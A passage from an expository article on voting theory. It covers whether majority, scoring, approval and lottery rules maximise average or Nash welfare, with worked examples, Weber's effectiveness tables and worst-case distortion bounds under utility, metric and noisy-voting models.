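Here M limits how large the utilities are, while σ²_c and σ²_ε are the variances of the constants and the errors. In his example, utilities lie between −9 and 9, and the standard deviation of the constants is as large as their average. An electorate of 600,000 is then enough to come within about 1% of the utility range with 99% probability. The same theorem covers the 0-to-1 scale, since rescaling replaces each voter's real stakes with a 1. If the stakes have a standard deviation of 1, then 80,000 voters are enough to come within 0.1 of the best average with 99% probability.

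The results extend to ballots that collect much less information, but they need stronger assumptions. Suppose voters' utilities come from the same symmetric distribution, whatever order they rank the candidates in. With three candidates, the Borda count then almost always elects a candidate with the best or nearly the best sum in a large electorate. With more candidates, the ideal points for each place depend on the distribution. For seven candidates and normally distributed utilities, the ideal points are 1, 0.56, 0.26, 0, −0.26, −0.56 and −1, whereas equal Borda steps would give the top four places 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. Approval voting does equally well if voters' utilities for the candidates they approve come from one distribution and their utilities for the rest come from another. Condorcet methods succeed when the average voter and the median voter favour the same candidate in each pair.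 This condition fails in the 51–49 election, where the median voter gains 1 from A but the average voter loses 4.39.

All of this depends on independence, and in particular on voters' stakes being unrelated to which candidate they prefer. Pivato states explicitly that in his model for ranked ballots, voters with one ranking cannot have systematically stronger preferences than voters with another. This condition often fails in politics. For example, a proposal to close a village school matters enormously to the village and hardly at all to the taxpayers who would save a little money.

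Suppose 60 voters gain 1 from A, 40 gain 1 from B, and the theorist's scale doubles the utilities recorded for the 40. A is better by 60 to 40, but the recorded totals favour B by 80 to 60. With 60 million and 40 million voters the ratio would be the same, because the errors all favour B and so don't cancel out. The closer the election, the less distortion it takes to reverse the result. A 51–49 result flips if the scale inflates the minority's utilities by a little over 4%. Even under Lehtinen's limit of two to one, a mistaken comparison can overturn any majority smaller than two-thirds.

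The same example bears on his claim that a comparison is harmless if we apply it to every rule. Imagine two equally likely elections, each with 60 voters for A and 40 for B. The 40 have the doubled numbers in one election, and the 60 have them in the other. Under score voting, people write their numbers on their ballots, doubled or not. The resulting VSE values are as follows:

| | Majority rule | Score voting |
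|---|---|---|
| The doubled numbers reflect real stakes | 60% | 100% |
| Everyone's real stakes are equal | 100% | 0% |

A theorist who takes the doubled numbers at face value will report the first row, whichever row is true. The theorist applies the same interpersonal comparison to both rules, but that comparison still determines which rule looks better. Lehtinen reports that his simulation results have held under every change of interpersonal comparison so far, but he generated those comparisons at random. Random comparisons are the favourable case in Pivato's theorem, and they cannot show what happens when the voters who feel most strongly, or only say they do, are mostly on one side.

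## What can be proved about average welfare

Once a theorist has chosen a scale for voters' utilities, a candidate's expected total utility equals the sum of the candidate's expected utilities for each voter. To estimate candidate B's total utility for a hundred voters, the theorist can therefore estimate B's expected utility for each voter and add the hundred estimates. If voters' utilities are also independent of one another, the only evidence about a voter is that voter's own ballot, so the theorist can make these estimates one ballot at a time. This method doesn't work for the median utility or the utility of the worst-off voter, because both depend on the joint distribution of all the voters' utilities. This is much of what people mean when they say that the sum is simple enough to prove things with.

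### Two options

With two options, the method gives an argument for majority rule. In 1969 the political scientist Douglas Rae asked which voting rule a committee member would want before knowing what proposals would come up or which side they would take. He looked for the rule that gives the average member the best chance of being on the winning side, and Michael Taylor proved the same year that this is majority rule.

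If three voters each favour or oppose a change independently with probability one half, there are eight equally likely patterns of opinion. In two of them everyone agrees, and majority rule satisfies all three voters. In the other six it satisfies two of the three. That makes 18 satisfied voters out of a possible 24, so the average chance of getting one's way is 3/4. Under a dictator, one voter always gets their way and the other two each do half the time, for an average of 2/3. If change needs unanimity, it passes in only one of the eight patterns, where it satisfies all three voters. In the other seven the status quo satisfies 12 voters, for a total of 15 out of 24, or 5/8.

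The general result holds because, in every pattern, the majority side has at least as many voters as the other side. No rule can therefore satisfy more voters than majority rule does, either in a single pattern or on average. The coin tosses affect only the fractions. Majority rule would still do best if voters tended to agree with one another, or if nearly all of them disliked change.

The average chance of getting one's way measures utility if everyone gains the same amount from winning, but then the argument hardly depends on utilitarianism. Suppose each voter has a utility of 10 if their side wins and 1 if it loses. The majority's option gives 10 to more people than the alternative does. Any measure of welfare that treats voters alike and rises whenever someone gains will therefore rank that option higher, however much extra weight the measure gives to the badly off. The proxy version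 of the utilitarian claim holds here whichever of these measures is used.

### Unequal stakes

Simple majority rule can fail to maximize expected welfare when some voters have more at stake than others. Let wᵢ be the amount voter i can expect to gain if their side wins. As long as one person's vote is no evidence about another's stakes, the option whose supporters have the larger total of wᵢ also has the larger expected total welfare. The best rule is therefore a weighted majority in which each voter's weight is their expected stake.

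If the three voters above have stakes of 3, 1 and 1, the first voter should decide alone, because dictatorship gives an expected total of 4 (3 + ½ + ½) and majority rule gives 3.75 (three-quarters of 5). Stakes can also depend on which side a voter takes. If a supporter of change expects to gain 1 and an opponent expects to lose 3, change is worth having only when supporters outnumber opponents by more than three to one, which with three voters requires unanimity. So each rule in the example is best for some set of stakes, and the case for majority rule depends on not knowing who stands to gain or lose more.

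In 2006 Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson applied this reasoning to the votes that countries should have in a union. A country's weight should reflect how much its citizens can expect to gain in total when their representative's side wins, which depends on how far they agree. If they always agreed, a country with four times the population should have four times as many votes. If each citizen's opinion were an independent coin toss, the typical gap between the numbers of supporters and opponents would grow with the square root of the population, so the larger country should have only twice as many votes.

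Asking voters how much they have at stake wouldn't work well, since they would have a reason to exaggerate. *Optimal social choice functions* (Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues, 2015) reports a result by Yaron Azrieli and Semin Kim for votes between two options. The rules that maximise welfare without giving anyone a reason to lie are weighted majority rules. The designer has to set the weights in advance from what they know about the voters. A utilitarian designer who knew that a village would suffer badly from losing its school would give the villagers extra votes on whether to close it. Most democrats would refuse to do this. They would accept the calculation but reject total welfare as the standard for choosing a rule.

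### Turnout as a measure of stakes

Extra votes may be unnecessary if people can choose not to vote. Suppose 10,000 taxpayers would each gain 1 from closing a school and 500 villagers would each lose 40. The total loss of 20,000 is twice the total gain, but if everyone votes, the school closes by 10,000 votes to 500.

Suppose voting is optional and takes some effort. A self-interested person votes only if their stake, multiplied by the chance that their vote decides the result, outweighs the effort. If the effort required is spread evenly across people from zero upwards, and a voter on either side has the same chance of casting the deciding vote, a villager is 40 times as likely to vote as a taxpayer. If 1% of the taxpayers vote, 40% of the villagers do, and the village wins by 200 votes to 100, which is the ratio of the total stakes.

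The two sides will have slightly different chances of casting the deciding vote, but this difference can't reverse the result. Suppose the villagers expected to lose. One extra vote matters only if it makes or breaks a tie, and the side that is behind is more likely to be one vote short than one vote ahead. Each villager's vote would then be more likely to matter than a taxpayer's. Since the villagers also have more at stake in total, they would cast more votes on average, which contradicts the assumption that they expected to lose.

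A 2012 draft of *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare* establishes that vote shares favour the utilitarian choice when costs are uniform, and that this result still holds under uncertainty about the electorate as a whole. In the published version, Krishna and Morgan (2015) let values, costs and the size of the electorate all vary at random. They identify conditions under which majority rule makes the utilitarian choice with probability one in a large election, and show that it can fail to do so when those conditions are not met.

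The result might fail if voting were five times as much trouble for the villagers, perhaps because the polling station is in town. Their expected turnout would drop to 8%, or 40 votes, and the school would close. The theory also applies only to people who weigh up the chance of deciding the result. In a national election that chance is so small that most voters must turn out from duty or habit, and their votes are little guide to what they stand to gain. Krishna and Morgan have found a real advantage of voluntary voting, but it probably matters more in a quiet local referendum than in a presidential election.

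Other rules can make use of voluntary turnout. *Linear voting rules* (Grüner and Tröger, 2018) finds the best utilitarian rule for choosing between two options when voting takes effort. This rule gives votes for the two options different weights and selects a default if the weighted total falls below a threshold. The usual kind of quorum rule is not optimal.

### When the Condorcet winner has the largest sum

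With three or more candidates, majorities can form a cycle, so majority rule may not pick a winner. *Condorcet meets Bentham* (Pivato 2015) shows that if the utilities in a population satisfy a certain statistical condition, a Condorcet winner exists and has the highest total utility. Every Condorcet method then elects the utilitarian choice.

The simplest case is the one mentioned earlier, where the median voter and the average voter favour the same candidate in every pair. The majority then prefers whichever candidate in a pair has the larger sum of utilities. Because these sums can't form a cycle, majority preferences can't either, and a candidate who beats every other one-to-one has the largest sum.

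Pivato also proves that if certain plausible random processes generate people's utilities, a large population will satisfy his condition with very high probability. The working-paper version, Pivato (2014), adds that the utilitarian candidate is then the equilibrium outcome of several voting games, so strategic voters would elect the same person. How reassuring this is depends on whether the assumed processes are in fact plausible. In the school dispute, the median taxpayer gains 1 while the average resident loses, and having many people involved doesn't change that.

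### The best points for each place

Pivato's theorem identifies electorates in which a whole class of rules works well. A different set of assumptions picks out one best rule for ranked ballots. Suppose voters draw their utilities independently from the same distribution, and that swapping the candidates' names would leave this distribution unchanged. If a voter ranks B second, we then know that B has the second-highest of that voter's utilities, and nothing else about how much the voter likes B. Write sₖ for the expected utility of the candidate whom a voter ranks in place k. Given all the ballots, B's expected sum is

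s₁ × (voters ranking B first) + s₂ × (voters ranking B second) + …

This is the formula for a positional scoring rule. No other rule that uses ranked ballots can have a higher expected sum, because this one elects the candidate with the highest expected sum for every possible set of ballots.

Apesteguia, Ballester and Ferrer (2011), in *On the Justice of Decision Rules*, proved the result voter by voter in this way, assuming that a voter's utilities for different candidates are independent too. Boutilier and colleagues showed that the result holds without this last assumption, even if a voter who likes one candidate is more likely to like the others. They used Peyton Young's 1975 theorem that scoring rules are the only rules that treat all voters alike, treat all candidates alike and meet two further conditions. The first is that if two electorates would separately elect the same candidate,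 they must elect that candidate when they vote together. The second is that if one electorate has a clear winner, enough copies of it must be able to outvote any other electorate. Choosing the candidate with the largest expected sum of utilities meets both conditions, because joining two electorates adds their expected sums.

The points depend on the distribution. If utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, three candidates' utilities cut the interval into four pieces with the same average length. The expected utilities are therefore 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Subtracting 1/4 and doubling gives 1, 1/2 and 0, which is the Borda count. Other distributions give different points for second place:

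| Utilities of the three candidates | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly high (density rises steadily from 0 to 1) | 1 | 4/7 | 0 |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Mostly low (exponential) | 1 | 1/3 | 0 |

Apesteguia and colleagues prove the general pattern. When voters tend to like the candidates, they value their top choices similarly and avoiding the bad candidates matters most, so the best rule's points fall faster near the bottom of the ranking. When voters think little of most candidates, the largest gap in value is between their first and second choices, and the best rule moves towards plurality.

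The 100-voter election from the start shows how much this can matter. If second place earns t points, A has 40 points, B has 25 + 75t and C has 35 + 25t. All three tie at t = 1/5, and B wins when t is larger. In the first version of the election, the average utilities of voters' first, second and third choices are 10, 5.85 and 0.75, which makes second place worth 0.55 points and elects B. In the second version, where the larger blocs care little for B, the averages are 10, 1.75 and 0.75, so second place is worth only 0.11 points and A wins. Each winner has the highest total utility, but the ballots are the same in both versions, so whoever chose the points would have to know in advance which version applied.

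### Weber's percentages

The theorem shows which points are best but not how much better they are. Weber (1978), in *Comparison of Public Choice Systems*, had already worked this out for uniform utilities, using the measure now known as VSE. His voters have no information about who is ahead, and the electorate is very large. endolith, in *Some quotes from Weber (1978)*, has transcribed the main results:

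| Candidates | Borda | Plurality | Best vote-for-or-against | Vote for half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.6% | 81.6% | 81.6% | 81.6% |
| 3 | 86.6% | 75.0% | 87.5% | 75.0% |
| 5 | 91.3% | 64.5% | 87.0% | 79.1% |
| 10 | 95.3% | 49.8% | 88.1% | 83.0% |
| Limit | 100% | 0% | 92.3% | 86.6% |

With m candidates, Weber's formulas for effectiveness are √(m/(m+1)) for Borda and √(3m)/(m+1) for plurality. Both match the figures in the table, and both can be derived with a shortcut. In a large electorate, a scoring rule's effectiveness is the correlation between the points a voter gives a candidate and the candidate's utility for that voter, multiplied by √(m/(m−1)) because every ballot carries the same total number of points. The correlation is √((m−1)/(m+1)) for Borda and √(3(m−1))/(m+1) for plurality, and multiplying each by √(m/(m−1)) gives Weber's formulas.

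With two candidates, every rule in the table is equivalent to majority rule, which loses about 18% of the possible gain because votes don't show how strongly people feel. As the number of candidates grows, a plurality ballot gives less information about any one candidate, while a long ranking nearly determines the voter's utilities. For example, someone who ranks a candidate 25th out of 99 probably has a utility of about 0.75 for that candidate.

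The 87.5% for three candidates is slightly better than Borda, which is consistent with the theorem because Borda is the best rule only among those that use ranked ballots. In this system a voter chooses between voting for one candidate and voting against one. With three candidates, that is the same as approving one or two of them, so the figure is for approval voting. An approval ballot shows whether the voter's middle candidate is closer to the best or to the worst, which a ranking doesn't show.

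### Armstrong and Mattei's extension

All of these results take the sum as the goal. Armstrong and Mattei (2026), in *Optimal Voting*, ask what happens if it isn't. They score candidates by a power mean, a measure of welfare with one adjustable parameter p:

W(p) = ((u₁ᵖ + u₂ᵖ + … + uₙᵖ)/n)^(1/p)

The power mean of voters' utilities is the ordinary average at p = 1. At p = 0 it is defined as the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of all n utilities, which economists call Nash welfare. It approaches the utility of the worst-off voter as p falls towards minus infinity, and that of the best-off voter as p rises towards infinity. Suppose one candidate gives two voters utilities of 9 and 1, and another gives them 4 each. The first candidate has the higher average, 5 compared with 4, but the second has the higher Nash welfare, 4 compared with 3. The candidates tie at p = 1/2.

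The expected value of a power mean usually doesn't split into one term per voter, because the whole average is raised to the power 1/p before the expectation is taken. Armstrong and Mattei point out two exceptions, p = 1 and p = 0. At p = 1 the exponent is 1, so the expectation splits. At p = 0 the measure is a product, and the expected value of a product of independent quantities is the product of their expected values. The logarithm of that product is a sum with one term per voter, so the best rule is again a scoring rule. For n voters, place k earns n log E[U₍ₖ₎^(1/n)] points, where U₍ₖ₎ is the utility of a voter's kth choice.

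For other values of p, a large electorate comes to the rescue. When there are many voters, the average inside the formula rarely strays far from its expected value, and over such a short range the curve that raises it to the power 1/p is almost a straight line. The expected value then splits after all, apart from a small error. Armstrong and Mattei prove that, for every finite p, a scoring rule does as well as any ranked rule can in the limit. The points for place k are

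sₖ = E[(U₍ₖ₎ᵖ − 1)/p], or E[log U₍ₖ₎] when p = 0

"In the limit" means that, as the number of voters grows, the welfare the scoring rule loses compared with the best possible ranked rule goes to zero as a fraction of what a random choice of winner loses. Among scoring rules, only this one and those with rescaled versions of its points achieve this. The theorem also requires utilities to be positive and not too extreme, which holds whenever they lie between two fixed positive numbers.

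For three candidates with uniform utilities and the Nash measure, the expected logarithms of a voter's first, second and third highest utilities are −1/3, −5/6 and −11/6. Adding 11/6 to each and rescaling so that first place is worth 1 point makes second place worth 2/3 of a point, compared with 1/2 under Borda. The exact formula gives about 0.645 for two voters and 0.661 for ten, so the limit is a good approximation even for a small committee. For other values of p above −1/2, second place in this example is worth 2/(p + 3) of a point.

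These points can change the winner. Suppose A is first on 48 ballots, second on 10 and last on 42, while B is first on 30, second on 45 and last on 25. Borda elects A by 53 points to 52.5. With the Nash points B wins easily, by 60 to 54.7, because fewer voters put B last. The third candidate trails in both counts. A close election like this one says little about the average cost of using the wrong points, but the correlation shortcut works for the Nash measure too if we use the logarithms of utilities. For three candidates with independent uniform utilities, a large electorate has these effectiveness scores:

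| Points | Scored by the sum | Scored by the Nash measure |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality (1, 0, 0) | 75.0% | 57.7% |
| Borda (1, 1/2, 0) | 86.6% | 75.0% |
| Nash points (1, 2/3, 0) | 85.0% | 76.4% |
| Veto (1, 1, 0) | 75.0% | 72.2% |

The table gives fairly good support to the proxy version. A theorist who wrongly took the sum as the goal would recommend Borda, which is only 1.4 percentage points short of the best rule by the Nash measure. But the same theorist would report that plurality and veto, in which voters name only the candidate they like least, are equally good, when they are more than 14 points apart by the Nash measure.

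The worst-off and best-off voters need separate proofs, since the utility of the worst-off voter can't be split into a sum over voters, even approximately. Apesteguia and colleagues found the rule that is exactly optimal for the worst-off voter. It is not in general a scoring rule, but they approximated it by one that gives 1, 3/4 and 0 points in the uniform example. Armstrong and Mattei prove that veto is the only scoring rule that is optimal in the limit, assuming that all utilities are independent and that the lowest ones are not too rare. In a large electorate, the voter worst off under a candidate is almost always someone who ranked that candidate last, so only last places matter. The approximation gives a different answer because it allows people to be nearly as miserable with their first choice as with their last. For the best-off voter, the best scoring rule is plurality.

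Armstrong and Mattei also study rules that choose the winner by lottery, with each candidate's chance proportional to their points. These rules lose a lot of welfare, but they give nobody a reason to vote strategically. For every power mean, including both extremes, the best such rule uses plurality's points, which means drawing one ballot at random and electing its first choice. If voters are independent and the candidates interchangeable, we can't learn anything from one voter's ballot about what the others want. The others can expect the same welfare from any candidate, so we may as well elect that voter's favourite.

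### What remains of the argument from simplicity

Boutilier and colleagues said in 2015 that many of their optimality results depended on using the sum of utilities. That was a fair reason for theorists to work with the sum, but it is a weaker one now. There is an exact theorem of the same kind for the Nash measure, and one for other finite power means when the electorate is large.

Any measure that transforms each voter's utility and then adds up the results, not just the plain sum, splits exactly by voter, for any number of voters. For instance, a prioritarian might add up the square roots of utilities. With three uniform candidates, the best points are then 1, 4/7 and 0. In any given election, the sum of square roots ranks the candidates in the same order as the power mean with p = 1/2. The power mean fails to split only because of its final step, which changes the units of welfare and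 therefore how one weighs a chance of a very good result against a chance of a bad one. So the argument from simplicity rules out some rivals to the sum, such as the median and the utility of the worst-off voter, but it doesn't favour adding utilities over adding some function of them.

The sum doesn't require a zero point for welfare, which is a better practical argument for it than the ease of proving theorems. Adding 1 to everyone's utility for every candidate never changes which candidate has the largest sum, but it can change which one has the largest Nash welfare. If uniform utilities run from 1 to 2 instead of from 0 to 1, the best scoring rule for Nash welfare gives second place about 0.53 points instead of 0.67, while Borda remains the best rule for the sum. Anyone who uses the Nash measure therefore has to decide what counts as zero welfare. Lottery-based utilities don't supply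 a zero, as the previous section explained, and it is hard to see how a voter's rating of a candidate could.

### Independent voters and interchangeable candidates

The theorem about two options and equal stakes holds regardless of how voters' opinions are related. The theorems about scoring rules need much stronger assumptions. They treat the candidates as interchangeable, which makes every ranking equally likely on every ballot. Theorists call this assumption impartial culture. Under it, no candidate is more popular than another except by chance, and there are no parties. Boutilier and colleagues themselves describe it as unrealistic.

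This also means that the choice of winner barely affects average welfare in these models. With a million independent voters and three candidates, a random candidate gives the average voter a utility of 0.5, and the best candidate gives about 0.500244. Plurality achieves three-quarters of that gain and Borda achieves 87%, a difference of about 0.00003 per voter. Armstrong and Mattei acknowledge that every rule's expected welfare converges to the same value as the electorate grows, and that their definition of optimality magnifies the remaining differences. Weber's percentages also magnify them. They accurately measure how much of the small possible gain each rule achieves, but in a real election one candidate can be far better than another for most of the country.

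Independence matters because, if voters' utilities are related, other people's ballots can help show how much a voter values their second choice. Suppose voters and candidates sit along a line from left to right, and nearly everyone on both wings ranks B second. B is then probably in the middle and tolerable to both sides. A second place for B deserves more points than a second place for an extremist whom a few nearby voters prefer to centrist candidates, but a scoring rule has to give both the same.

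Armstrong and Mattei dropped these assumptions and searched for the best points in simulated elections with 100 voters and 20 candidates. When they made some candidates systematically better than others, the best points kept much the same shape as in the theorem, but drifted from it as the candidates became more unequal. They then placed voters and candidates at random in a space and let utility fall with distance, so that voters' utilities were no longer independent. Here the best points were usually very different from the theorem's, by more than simulation noise could explain. When the space was a cube, Borda did almost as well as the best points they found, for every power mean they tried. The best lottery also changed, and sometimes gave points to more than one candidate per ballot.

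These searches covered only scoring rules, so they can't show that a scoring rule is the best choice in such a space, and a Condorcet method might do better. Boutilier and colleagues suggest choosing points without assuming independence, by collecting sample elections with known utilities and finding the points that would have done best in them. They prove that the number of samples needed grows only slightly faster than the number of candidates, though finding the best points for a given sample is computationally hard. They say the same approach could in principle work for other measures of welfare, including the utility of the worst-off. With this approach, the sum of utilities loses most of its mathematical advantage over other measures, and the quality of the chosen points depends on how closely the sample resembles the elections in which people will use the rule.

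## Worst-case guarantees when only rankings are known

A rule that maximises expected welfare under one distribution of utilities may do badly under another, and nobody knows which distribution a real electorate comes from. Procaccia and Rosenschein (2006), in *The distortion of cardinal preferences in voting*, proposed a test that doesn't need one. Take a set of ranked ballots and consider all the utilities that could have produced them. In each case, divide the best candidate's utilitarian sum by the sum of the candidate the rule elects. The largest ratio that can arise in any election is the rule's distortion:

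distortion(rule) = max [W(best) / W(rule)]

A perfect rule would have a distortion of 1, and a rule with a distortion of 4 always picks an option with at least a quarter of the highest possible total utility. Procaccia and Rosenschein were thinking of software agents, which usually have an exact utility for every option even when the election uses only their rankings.

### Fifty-one voters against forty-nine

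Suppose each voter's utilities for A and B total 1. Fifty-one voters slightly prefer A, with a utility of about 1/2 for each. The other 49 have a utility of 1 for B and 0 for A. A wins the vote 51 to 49, but B's total utility is about 74.5, 2.9 times A's total of about 25.5.

Electing B would be no safer, because the same ballots could come from 51 voters who care only about A and 49 who are almost indifferent, which would give B a total utility of 24.5 and A 75.5. Majority rule can never do much worse than it does when the 51 are almost indifferent and the 49 care only about B. At least half the voters get a utility of at least 1/2 from the winner, so the winner has at least a quarter of the total utility and the loser at most three-quarters, a ratio of at most 3.

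A coin toss does better than majority rule on this test. The two candidates' total utilities add up to 100, so the toss yields 50 on average whatever the utilities are. Neither candidate can have more than 75.5, so the worst ratio is about 1.5. On Weber's average-case measure, however, majority rule scores 81.6% with two candidates and a coin toss scores 0%. Lotteries like this one do well throughout the work on distortion because they hedge between the different utilities that could lie behind the ballots, even very unlikely ones.

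The test requires no voter model, but it does require a scale for utilities. If utilities could be any size, one voter might have a million units at stake, and even the best lottery over m candidates could have a distortion of order m. Boutilier and colleagues make each voter's utilities sum to 1 so that all voters have equal weight. Because distortion is a ratio, it also requires a zero point. Adding 1 to every utility in the example leaves B ahead by 49 points but reduces the ratio from 2.9 to 1.4. Comparing sums of utilities requires no zero point, as the previous section explained, so using distortion gives up this practical advantage.

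### More candidates

With more candidates, the Borda count has no guarantee at all. Suppose 30 voters rank four candidates ABCD, 30 rank them CBDA and 30 rank them DBAC. B wins the Borda count with 180 points to 120 for each of the others. B is also the Condorcet winner, beating each rival by 60 to 30. But if every voter cares only about their first choice, A, C and D each have a utility sum of 30 and B has zero, so the ratio of their sums to B's is infinite. The survey *Distortion in Social Choice Problems*, by Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, credits the result about Borda to Procaccia and Rosenschein. The example shows that every Condorcet method also lacks a guarantee.

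Plurality would elect A, C or D here. Thirty voters rank the winner first, and a voter's favourite among four candidates must have at least 1/4 of that voter's utility, so the winner's sum is at least 7.5. A rival could then have at most 47.5, for a ratio of 6.3. In general, a plurality winner among m candidates comes first on at least 1/m of the ballots and has at least 1/m of each of those voters' utility. The distortion is therefore at most m², or 100 with ten candidates.

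No deterministic rule (one that doesn't use chance) can improve on m² by more than a constant factor. To see why, suppose there are eight groups of ten voters, and each group ranks a different candidate first. Four groups rank a ninth candidate, Y, second, and the other four rank a tenth, Z, second. A rule that elects Y or Z risks an infinite ratio, since voters may care only about their first choice. Suppose the rule instead elects a candidate whose supporters rank Y second. Those ten supporters may value all ten candidates equally, while every other voter splits their utility equally between their top two. The winner's total utility is then 1, and Z's is 21.

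Boutilier and colleagues lowered the figure with a lottery. Their harmonic rule gives a candidate 1/k points for each voter who ranks them kth. Each voter's utilities total 1, and the candidates ranked above the kth have at least as much utility as the kth, so the kth has at most 1/k. A candidate's points are therefore an upper limit on their total utility. Half the time, the rule draws a candidate uniformly at random, and otherwise it draws one with chances proportional to points. If the best candidate has many points, the points-based draw elects them fairly often. If they have few, their total utility is also low, and a uniformly drawn candidate isn't much worse on average. The distortion is at most 2√(m(ln m + 1)).

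With 100 candidates, the formula gives 47, compared with a limit of 10,000 for plurality. With ten candidates it gives 11.5, which is worse than the guarantee of 10 from drawing a candidate at random. The formula gives a better guarantee than the random draw only when there are at least 15 candidates. *Computational Aspects of Distortion* (2024) points out that results about growth rates can hide constants that matter.

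No lottery can do better than order √m. Suppose 1,000 voters choose among 100 candidates, and ten of the candidates each come first on 100 ballots. Any lottery gives at least one of these ten a chance of 10% or less. That candidate's supporters might care about no other candidate, while the other 900 voters are indifferent among all 100. The candidate's total utility is then 109 and every other candidate's is 9, so the lottery yields at most 19 on average. Ebadian and colleagues later found a rule that achieves order √m without the logarithm.

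### Distance instead of utility

In *Approximating Optimal Social Choice under Metric Preferences* (2015), Elliot Anshelevich, Onkar Bhardwaj and John Postl replaced the fixed total with the assumption that voters and candidates are points in an unknown space, which may have several political dimensions. The distance between a voter and a candidate measures how bad the candidate is for that voter, so voters rank nearer candidates higher. Distances obey the triangle inequality, which means that going from one point to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. Metric distortion is the worst-case ratio of the winner's total distance from all voters to the lowest such total for any candidate.

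In the 51–49 election, 49 voters could be at B's position and 51 just on A's side of the midpoint between the candidates, who are 1 apart. The voters' total distance is then about 74.5 from A and 25.5 from B, the same numbers as before. If the voters split evenly, the ratio of these totals rises to 3, so no deterministic rule can guarantee anything lower.

Anshelevich and his co-authors conjectured that some rule achieves 3. The best they could prove was 5, for the Copeland rule, a Condorcet method that elects the candidate with the most one-to-one victories. Vasilis Gkatzelis, Daniel Halpern and Nisarg Shah settled the conjecture in 2020. They showed that in every election some candidate c passes a matching test. We can pair each voter v with a voter u, using everyone once in each role, so that v likes c at least as much as u's favourite, t. This makes c at most three times as costly as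 the best candidate, o:

d(v, c) ≤ d(v, t) ≤ d(v, o) + d(o, u) + d(u, t) ≤ d(v, o) + 2d(u, o)

The first step holds because v likes c at least as much as t, the second follows from the triangle inequality, and the third holds because t is u's favourite. Adding up the inequalities for all the pairs gives c's total cost on the left and three times o's total cost on the right. The hard part was proving that such a candidate always exists.

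Fatih Kizilkaya and David Kempe later found a simpler rule, Plurality Veto, with the same guarantee. Each candidate starts with one point per first-place vote. The voters then take turns removing a point from whichever remaining candidate they like least, and the last candidate with a point wins. In the 100-voter election from the start, A begins with 40 points, but 60 voters rank A last. C begins with 35 points, but 40 voters rank C last. Both run out of points whatever order the voters go in, so B wins.

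Choosing the winner by lottery can bring worst-case distortion below 3. Drawing one ballot at random and electing its first choice achieves just under 3. Moses Charikar and colleagues reached 2.753 in 2024, and two independent papers reached 2.5 in 2026. Shah's *Draw, Then Draw* (2026) then lowered the figure to 2.1441. In *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (2026), Cai, Frank and colleagues reached 2.1248; no lottery can do better than 2.1126. Their rule is based on a game in which one player draws candidates from a lottery, another names a challenger, and a random voter picks a favourite among them. The rule draws the winner from the first player's best lottery. The main ideas of the proof came from the AI models GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

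A lottery over many candidates would be hard to explain to voters. Seddighin and Seddighin (2026), in *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates*, proved that a lottery over two candidates can always achieve a distortion below 3, though their proof guarantees only a minuscule improvement. When half the voters share a first choice, the guarantee improves to 7/3. According to *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules* (2026), the best distortion a lottery rule can guarantee is 3 if it uses only the size of each one-to-one majority, and 4 if it uses only who won each contest.

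These advances concern rules that no country uses. The more familiar plurality and Borda rules both have a metric distortion of 2m − 1, which is 19 with ten candidates. Anshelevich and colleagues report in their survey that the distortion of instant-runoff voting grows far more slowly, between order √(log m) and order log m, and that the distortion of approval voting has no finite bound.

The distance assumption is stronger than it looks, because it requires a voter who is indifferent between two very different options to be far from both. In the vote on closing a village school, 10,000 taxpayers gain 1 each from closure and 500 villagers lose 40 each. If the villagers are located exactly at "keep the school", the two options are 40 apart, and each taxpayer must be about 20 away from both. Closure then costs 215,000 in total and keeping the school costs 205,000, for a ratio of 1.05. Closing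 the school does twice as much harm as good, but the ratio is close to 1 because the model assigns the taxpayers a large cost whichever option wins.

### Why Borda comes first on one test and last on another

When utilities are independent and uniform, Borda has the highest average welfare of any ranked rule. But when each voter's utilities total 1, Borda's distortion is infinite, while plurality's is of the best possible order. The 90-voter election shows how both can be true. If utilities are uniform between 0 and 1, a voter's four candidates are worth 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 on average, in order of preference. B, whom everyone ranks second, has an expected sum of 54, and the other three have 42 each, so Borda makes the best available choice by electing B. Its distortion is infinite because the same ballots could also come from 90 people who all find their second choice worthless.

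A worst-case figure is useful to someone who fears that a rule will face elections unlike any model. It doesn't measure how often the bad case happens, and here that case requires an extreme pattern in every bloc at once. Boutilier and colleagues call the worst-case model the least practical of the three they studied. When they tested rules on simulated utilities and a real data set, Borda's expected distortion was very low.

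### When weak preferences make noisy votes

Part of the trouble is that standard distortion assumes that people rank perfectly even when they barely care. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, assume instead that voters make mistakes, and make more of them when two candidates are close in utility. Utilities lie between 0 and 1. A voter with utility x for one candidate and z for another ranks the first above the second with probability

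1 / (1 + e^(−β(x − z)))

The parameter β measures how reliably voters rank candidates by utility. At β = 5, a voter with utility 1 for B and 0 for A ranks them in the wrong order less than 1% of the time. If the utilities differ by only 0.2, the voter gets the order wrong 27% of the time, and an indifferent voter is equally likely to rank either candidate first.

This changes the result in both of the earlier examples. In the 51–49 election, the 51 nearly indifferent voters now split about evenly and almost all of the other 49 vote for B, so B wins by about 74 to 26. Those vote totals are almost the same as the sums of utilities. In the 90-voter election, suppose again that voters care only about their first choice, but they no longer agree on who comes second. The 60 voters who care about neither A nor B split evenly between them, so A beats B by about 60 to 30. C and D each beat B by about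 the same margin. B, previously the Condorcet winner, is now the Condorcet loser, and neither Borda nor Copeland would elect B in a large electorate.

Alipour and Goyal prove that Borda and Copeland both have a distortion of at most β(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)), however many candidates there are. The table compares this result at β = 5 with the results for the two older models.

| Rule | Utilities total 1 | Cost is distance | Noisy rankings, β = 5 |
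|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | order m² | 2m − 1 | at least about m/2 − 1, up to 73 |
| Borda | infinite | 2m − 1 | at most 5.1 |
| Copeland | infinite | 5 | at most 5.1 |
| First choice on a random ballot | order m^1.5 | just under 3 | order m |

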